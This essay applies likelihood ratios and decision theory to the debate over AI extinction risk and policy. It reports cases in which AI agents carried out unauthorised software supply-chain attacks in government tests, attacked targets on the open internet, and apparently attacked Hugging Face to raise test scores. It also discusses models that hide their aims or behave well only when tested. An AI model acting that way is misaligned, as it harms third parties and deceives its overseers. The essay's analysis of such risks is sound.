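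The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous requests.

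Here we do have likelihoods. If someone gave us one of the two models without its label, and it attacked in three of ten independent runs of the same test, the likelihood ratio would be

(0.292/0.063)³ × (0.708/0.937)⁷ ≈ 14

in favour of Astra. This works just like the coin with a bias of 0.8, but only for this test.

The difference between 29.2% and 6.3% has at least two possible causes. Astra may be more willing to break the rules, or it may be better at completing an attack once it has started. Irregular's results make the second explanation quite plausible. AISI could distinguish between the two by counting attempts as well as completed attacks.

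Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's own simulation flagged 34 serious problems for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. This doesn't contradict the hacking test result, since a model can behave better in most work and worse in a particular kind of hacking test. "Astra is less safe than Sol" is a composite hypothesis, so its likelihood depends on how much weight we give each kind of task.

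In August, AISI disclosed that agents had attacked targets on the open internet while it was testing seven models in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. According to IT Brief UK, AISI similarly explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective. If almost any capable agent would have done this, the attacks are weak evidence that these models have unusually bad goals and better evidence that capable agents need strong restrictions.

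To judge whether oversight will work, we also need to know whether people notice bad behaviour in time and can stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes measuring the probability that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and the probability that they successfully intervene when they do. Detection counts as timely only if an effective response is still possible. By this standard, detection was late in the real attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. We can't estimate the rate of timely detection from one case, but repeated exercises could let us do so.

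Even a reliable rate would apply only to present agents under present controls. To infer extinction from these tests, we have to assume that control doesn't keep pace as agents improve, and that a failure of control would eventually kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that even small risks add up over thousands of years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. This is correct if the risk stays constant, but the risk might fall as people learn, and AISI's tests can't show whether it will.

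### Do missing warning signs count?

AI has not killed large numbers of people or openly tried to take over a country. Doubters often treat this as evidence against the extinction hypothesis. People who expect catastrophe reply that the hypothesis never predicted early proof, so the lack of proof is no reason to disbelieve it.

The reply is partly right. If a sign is equally improbable whether or not AI will cause extinction, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Someone who still thinks extinction improbable should say that this is because their prior is low.

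But probability theory sets a limit on this defence. If seeing a sign would support extinction, then not seeing it must count against extinction, at least a little. Suppose an open attempt at takeover had a 10% chance of happening by now if AI will cause extinction and a 1% chance if it won't. Seeing one would favour extinction by 10 to 1. Not seeing one gives a ratio of

0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91

which lowers a 10% estimate to 9.2%. If the chances were 90% and 10% instead, the absence would lower it to 1.2%. So the dispute is about how early the extinction hypothesis predicts visible trouble. People can't have it both ways by calling each incident strong evidence for catastrophe and each quiet month irrelevant, unless they also think such incidents would have been rare in either case.

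If AI is scheming, and would hide its aims until it could win, we should expect few open attacks, so months without one are only weak evidence against that version of the hypothesis. But an open attack like the one in July is then evidence against it. Explaining the quiet months by scheming also adds an assumption to the hypothesis, just as Copernicus had to assume that the stars were distant.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Some readers who found the book unconvincing count that as evidence against its thesis. This inference is reasonable if a true thesis would probably have produced a better argument. It is weaker when based on a short book for the general public than when based on the whole technical literature.

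OpenAI cautions in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. If an unreliable model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each task, independently of the others, it would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure only 5% of the time. A clean record on 3,000 safety tests would therefore favour a perfectly reliable model over this one by 20 to 1. But the same record would be no evidence against a model that recognises tests and misbehaves only outside them.

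### From disaster to extinction

Even if all the worrying evidence from 2026 showed that AI will probably cause a terrible disaster, more evidence would be needed to conclude that it will cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: every human dies, civilisation collapses and can never recover, or people survive but permanently lose any real influence over the future. They stress that evidence for one step towards such an outcome doesn't automatically support the other steps.

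Their formula for the risk has two parts, one for outcomes that involve a disaster on the scale of civilisation and one for outcomes that don't. Applied to extinction alone, it is

P(extinction) = P(disaster) × P(extinction given disaster) + P(extinction without such a disaster)

Set the last term aside, and suppose that a disaster has a probability of 10% and that one disaster in a hundred would kill everyone. The risk of extinction is then 0.1%. Now some evidence doubles the probability of a disaster to 20%. What happens to the risk of extinction depends on which disasters have become more probable:

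- If all kinds have become more probable in the same proportion, it doubles to 0.2%.
- If only disasters that some people would survive have become more probable, it stays at 0.1%.
- If those disasters would also frighten governments into controlling AI, it might fall to 0.05%.

So evidence for severe harm can raise the probability of extinction, lower it, or leave it unchanged. To tell which, we need to know how probable extinction is if there is a disaster, and none of the tests or incidents described above measures that.

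Sienicki and Sienicki give reasons why this probability could be low. People live all over the world, they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some could adapt even if governments and industry collapsed. Mathematical models of connected networks show how failures can spread from electricity to communications to food supplies, but they don't show that everyone would die. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why every attempt to intervene, hide, adapt and rebuild would fail.

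Unlike a power cut or a plague, a misaligned superintelligence might look for survivors if it regarded people as a threat. Extinction could therefore be quite probable after that kind of disaster, even if it is rare after other kinds. But then the evidence has to favour that kind of disaster in particular. Agents that attack a company to raise their test scores are some evidence that AI systems can get out of control, but much weaker evidence that one will try to kill everyone.

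Research can still supply some of the missing evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people restore essential services after a specified disruption. They admit that we can't use the recovery rate from local failures as the probability of recovering from a global one, because there would be no outside help.

The three outcomes also need different evidence. People could lose control gradually, without any disaster, by handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. To find out whether that is happening, we would check whether institutions can still overrule or replace the AI systems they use. Hacking tests are of little use for this. If an AI took over every government and then looked after people well, that would be overwhelming evidence that people had lost control, but extinction would look less likely than if the AI didn't care whether they lived.

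## How to argue and decide when the strength of evidence is disputed

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even though nobody can calculate how strongly the evidence points towards extinction. Many people want them to rely on probabilities from experts and forecasters. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates are too poorly founded for that.

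### Too unreliable to use?

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with a record of similar events, with a theory that implies the number, or with her own proven skill.
2. No past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
3. No accepted theory implies a probability for it.
4. Nobody has demonstrated skill at forecasting events of this kind.
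5. So nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction.
6. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that they can't reasonably reject.
7. So governments should not restrict AI on the basis of these probabilities.

Forecasters call a set of similar past events a *reference class*. Insurers have a good reference class for car accidents, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

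*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, objects that people often forecast events without a clear reference class. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news outlets disagreed about whether it would. Metaculus's combined forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before it happened. This example shows that forecasters can do well without a close precedent if they have plenty of fresh evidence. But it is a single success, and invasions, unlike human extinction, have happened many times.

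Premise 3 is hard to dispute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also says there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published figures are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Risk scientists are often more tolerant. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), they accept a number as a statement of someone's beliefs if that person also describes the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is. For AI extinction, an honest person would often describe that knowledge as weak, so the two sides are closer than Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase suggests.

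For premise 4, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability of an event. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Suppose they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a common scoring rule, they would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that F scores better. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that nobody could ever detect an exaggeration like G's.

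That is too pessimistic. F and G need so many forecasts mainly because they answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference between them does. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A large tournament on rare events could therefore expose G. But the questions would have to be about things like bank failures and earthquakes, and someone who forecasts those well may know nothing about superintelligence. So premise 4 holds too, though more because extinction lacks similar events than because it is rare.

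### From "unreliable" to "ignore it"

The last steps are more doubtful. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, asks whether the uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast with no reference class or accepted theory behind it. In its reply, Metaculus asks them how much the risk would increase.

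Another reader of AI as Normal Technology adapts an example usually credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose we receive very reliable but vague information that aliens will arrive in 20 years. We would have no similar events to learn from and hardly any theory, yet nobody would conclude that we needn't prepare. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know the aliens are coming, whereas people dispute whether superintelligence is. Still, it shows that the lack of a reference class is not by itself a reason to do nothing.

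Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander agrees, but thinks we should also ask whether those policies would help if the risk were high. He seems right, since otherwise we would be testing the policies against only the low end of the range.

Premise 6 concerns political legitimacy rather than evidence, and it covers only policies that limit freedom. A government can fund research or prepare for emergencies without meeting that standard. It might also justify a restriction without citing a probability of extinction, for example by pointing to a demonstrated way that AI agents escape control. The argument is therefore a good reason not to put "10%" into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate, but it doesn't support using zero instead.

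### Two mistakes about ignorance

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, and that fears of extinction are therefore unfounded speculation. This is partly fair, because a claim that would fit any result gets no support from the result that occurs. But people sometimes go further and infer that if nobody can compute a likelihood, there is no evidence.

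A review of experiments on AI shows why that doesn't follow. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as deceiving people strategically or copying itself. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and would generalise to real use. The review's overall finding was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a term that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. For situational awareness, roughly an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the evidence leaned against loss of control.

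We can thus rate evidence as weakly supporting or opposing a hypothesis without assigning a number. But such ratings, like the IPCC's levels of confidence, cannot replace likelihoods. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025.

The opposite mistake is to infer that a risk is high because we can't rule it out. In *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a 2023 discussion of AI forecasts, one participant reasons that if we are maximally uncertain about the future, we should expect the atoms in the solar system to end up in a random arrangement. He concludes that, on this assumption, extinction is nearly certain, because hardly any arrangements contain living people. He admits that this is an oversimplification and that the assumption of maximal uncertainty may be unjustified.

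Counting the possible arrangements of atoms can't show that extinction is likely, because the same count would make it nearly certain that nobody will be alive tomorrow morning. We reject that conclusion because we know something about how the atoms in people behave from one day to the next. We know less about how they will behave over the next century, but treating every arrangement as equally probable for that reason relies on the principle of indifference and has the same problems.

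Another participant compares humanity to the pilot of an airliner who can control only the engines. She can't predict where the plane will come down, but she knows that it will and that few of the possible landings are good. This is a better argument, because it relies on knowledge of aeroplanes instead of ignorance. One reply is that a ship nobody can steer drifts harmlessly. Our inability to steer fits both comparisons, so we need other evidence about whether advanced AI is more like the plane or the ship.

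### Who has to prove it?

Andreessen also holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. This is correct in terms of odds, since someone who starts at a probability of one in 10,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 100 to reach 1%. But someone who starts at 10% is already well above 1% before seeing any evidence. Calling the claim extraordinary means giving it a low prior, which is part of what people disagree about.

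Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. In a footnote, they leave aside reasons forecasters might *underestimate* the risk, because advocates of restrictions are the ones who cite high estimates. Others would instead ask AI companies to prove that their models are safe.

To see what a burden of proof involves, suppose an action would prevent a harm that has probability p. Acting needlessly costs C, and failing to act when the harm is coming costs L. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × C, and from not acting it is p × L, so we should act if

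p > C / (C + L)

A burden of proof is in effect a probability threshold, and evidence alone can't set it, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If failing to act on a real danger is 99 times as bad as acting needlessly, we should act when the probability of danger is above 1%. A threshold of 50% is neutral only if both mistakes are equally bad. Requiring proof of danger before acting is therefore no more neutral than requiring proof of safety before building.

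Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof is also biased because some dangers are harder to study than others. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. The successes were weak evidence of safety, because nine flights in a row would succeed 39% of the time even if each had a one in ten chance of disaster. Uuk and colleagues similarly say that applying one standard to all risks is not neutral. For the most dangerous AI abilities, researchers may be unable to run realistic tests responsibly, so the evidence might stay weak even if the danger is real.

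This is a good reason not to treat weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but not a reason to think the danger is greater, since imaginary dangers are also hard to demonstrate. Casper and his co-authors also compare today's calls for more evidence with those that the tobacco and oil industries used to delay regulation. The history is worth knowing, but it is little help in judging who is right about AI. Honest sceptics also ask for more evidence, so we would expect such calls whether or not they were meant to delay regulation.

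Attaching the burden of proof to particular policies is more useful than attaching it to one side of the debate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan would require a stronger justification when a policy responds to harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't be the ones causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. These are all downsides of acting. The formula above implies that the list should also include the size of the harm and whether anyone could undo it.

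### Checks that need no model

People who can't agree on likelihoods can still check whether their own opinions are consistent. For example, if finding some evidence would support a hypothesis, not finding it must count against the hypothesis, as with the missing warning signs. Sometimes not finding the evidence shifts the case more than finding it would have.

Suppose someone thinks that next year's AI models will clearly beat this year's with a probability of 0.9 if AI is going to cause extinction, and 0.8 if it isn't. Then

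ratio if they do = 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125

ratio if they don't = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

If she starts at 10%, better models raise her estimate to 11.1%, and a year without progress lowers it to 5.3%. She expects progress either way, so it changes her estimate less than a halt, which would surprise her. Someone who becomes slightly more worried with every release must therefore be willing to become much less worried if the releases stop improving.

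In an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith recalls hearing someone say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That attitude fails the check, and so does a sceptic's habit of counting each quiet year as evidence of safety while explaining away each incident.

Carlsmith mainly discusses changes of mind that people can see coming. He points out that a rational person can sometimes predict which way new evidence will move her, though some think otherwise. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to read the result, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise to 100%. This is consistent because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, so the average of your possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, still equals your present one.

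He applies this to AI with an example about GPT-6, then far in the future. Suppose you think it has an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and that you would put doom at 50% if it were and at 10% if it weren't. Your estimate today should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

Someone who says 10% today, but knows she would say 50% on meeting such a model, is ignoring something she already believes. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These imply a risk of about 8% if such systems exist, yet he expected to be far more frightened when he faced one than an 8% risk would justify. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

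By the same rule, the sceptics in the forecasting study could give at most a 10% chance to a tenfold rise in their estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of doom below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the case for it, but would go above 1% if one did. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, her estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

The rule also reveals an error in the reply from Metaculus. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which she considers 1% likely. That is a thousandfold increase, but an event with a 1% chance can raise a probability at most a hundredfold. Her figures imply that the attack and the catastrophe both happening is ten times as probable as the catastrophe happening at all, which is impossible.

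It can sometimes be rational even for a sceptic to expect to become more worried. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You should expect to pass no sign and raise that figure to 10%, even though you also expect to survive. Someone who thinks that very powerful AI is likely, and that it would probably be safe, is in the same position. This reasoning justifies expecting a rise from 8% to 10%, but it doesn't justify expecting a rise from 8% to 50%.

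Both checks only find conflicts within one person's opinions, and Nina and Paul each pass them easily. Carlsmith also warns against keeping a bad estimate for the sake of consistency, since sometimes the earlier number was wrong and it is best to say "oops". We also shouldn't always defer to our future fears. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate now.

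### Making the dispute smaller

To bring two people closer to agreement, we have to get them to argue about specific rival hypotheses. Suppose Nina says that AI models will deceive people more as they become more capable. Paul could offer the rival hypothesis that companies will train models not to deceive, and that this will work increasingly well. Each of them could then predict how the next model will behave. If Paul said only that he doesn't believe in AI doom, Nina would have nothing to compare her claim with.

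They choose a fixed test and write down their forecasts before the model comes out, so that neither can claim afterwards to have expected whatever happened. Nina gives a 70% chance that the model will deceive its testers more often than the current one does, and Paul gives 20%. If it does, the result favours Nina's view by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours Paul's by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1.

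Writing forecasts down keeps people from revising them in hindsight, but a test is informative only if the forecasts differ. If both had said 70%, they would have learned nothing from the result about who was right. Accounts of AI that differ only about the distant future will often give the same forecast. The result also bears only on these two views, so Paul could lose and still believe, for some other reason, that humanity will survive.

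They must also agree on what the test measures. Uuk and colleagues found that experiments that observe whether a model deceives people gave the most robust evidence. Tests that ask a model about itself were hard to interpret, because it may have memorised the answers. Forecasts of AI progress have a related problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% probability that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. They agree with the forecast but think it means little, because the question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams. People can easily agree that an AI has passed an exam and still dispute what that implies about its power in the world.

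That is a reason to argue about mechanisms instead of whole futures. For example, an experiment could test whether training against deception makes models honest or better at hiding their deception. Researchers could train a model to deceive in two different ways, train it to stop the first, and see what happens to the second. If the second also fades, that supports honesty, and if it survives or gets subtler, that supports hiding. But such an experiment covers only one step in a long argument and uses today's models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists other research that is missing, including an analysis of which capabilities an AI would need to escape control and more realistic mathematical models of how it might undermine that control.

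### One policy that suits everyone and one that doesn't

Decisions can't wait until all this is finished, but they don't always require agreement. In the earlier study, sceptics and concerned researchers gave median estimates of 0.12% and 20% for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, where one unit is the cost of a rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents. The rule would cut the risk by a tenth. A ten-year ban on training more capable models would halve the risk but lose benefits worth 300 units.

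| | Reporting rule | Ten-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 300 |
| Benefit if the risk is 0.12% | 1.2 | 6 |
| Benefit if the risk is 20% | 200 | 1,000 |
| Worth its cost if the risk is above | 0.1% | 6% |

The reporting rule is worth adopting at both ends of the range, so sceptics and concerned researchers can support it without settling their disagreement. The ban, however, is clearly wrong at one end and clearly right at the other.

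The rule passes only narrowly at the low end, and would fail if it cut the risk by only a twentieth. It is a much safer choice if it has other uses. If reports also helped to prevent ordinary cyberattacks, and this alone was worth two units, the rule would be worth adopting even with no risk of extinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies. Their examples include incident reporting, whistleblower protections and early warning systems.

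The effect of a policy can be as uncertain as the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a ban would make extinction more likely, a ban is wrong at every probability in the range. A commenter on their first essay also notes that published probabilities of doom don't fit this kind of calculation. For the table we need the risk *without* the policy, but forecasters have usually included whatever policies they expect. Astronomers, for example, might put the risk of an asteroid impact near zero because they expect us to deflect any dangerous asteroid, so we can't infer from their estimate that deflection is unnecessary.

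The figure of 10,000 is also disputed, and it can matter more than the probability. Some people value humanity's survival enormously because of all the people who could live in the future. If the loss is 10 million units, the ban is justified at any probability above 0.006%, and even the sceptics' estimate is 20 times that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. Ignoring all small probabilities would also be a mistake, since a one in 10,000 chance of a vital part breaking is too high for a nuclear power plant. But with stakes this high, even a slight suspicion that the ban would backfire has an enormous effect on the calculation, which makes the result extremely sensitive to guesses.

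### Choosing when the range doesn't settle it

For decisions like the ban, some people propose rules that don't use a single probability. One is to choose the option we would regret less in its worst case. With the original figures, a ban would waste 294 units if the risk is 0.12%, and not banning would forgo 700 if it is 20%, so the rule favours the ban. If the highest credible estimate were 10%, not banning would forgo only 200, and the rule would favour no ban. Only the lowest and highest estimates affect the result, so the dispute shifts to which extreme opinions to take seriously.

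*AI as Normal Technology* recommends robustness, which means preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. The reporting rule meets this test, but Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that some policies help in one future and hurt in another. Publishing powerful models for anyone to use spreads the means of defence if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. Restricting access to the models reduces that danger but limits who has the means of defence, and compromise is unlikely to help. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now and to stay ready to change course. This advice isn't robust, because it relies on their own view of AI, and governments that change course can't recall models people have already downloaded.

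If no option is robust, we can at least prefer steps that we can undo. A one-year pause might cost 30 units instead of 300. If research during that year showed which end of the range is closer to the truth, the government could end the pause or extend it. But if the research produced only evidence that both sides expect, the government would have lost 30 units and would face the same choice a year later.

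Restrictions can be hard to undo too. The United States once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials eventually eased those limits. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI would instead escalate, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones, and each advance would create pressure for stricter rules. But according to the *International AI Safety Report*, if AI advances extremely fast and models often hide their aims, waiting until the danger is clear may leave too little time to prepare.

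### When precaution forbids everything

The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows it is safe. Nobody can show that building superintelligence is safe, so the principle forbids it.

But nobody can show that a lasting ban is safe either. Enforcing one might give a few governments that nobody could remove control of the world's computing, and might deprive humanity of a medicine it needs in a future pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if everyone depends on a few approved models, a single flaw or theft could do damage everywhere at once. So the principle forbids the ban as well, and since a society must either have a ban or not, it forbids every option.

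A defender of the principle can reply that these dangers are not equally serious, because we have better reasons to expect a superintelligence to escape than to expect the ban to end in tyranny. That may be true, but she is then comparing the evidence for two catastrophes, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

A weaker version avoids the contradiction. Under the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. Applied to AI, this would defeat the objection that we can't require incident reports until someone proves that AI is dangerous. It wouldn't settle the argument about the ban, because people who disagree about the risk also disagree about whether a ban is cost-effective.
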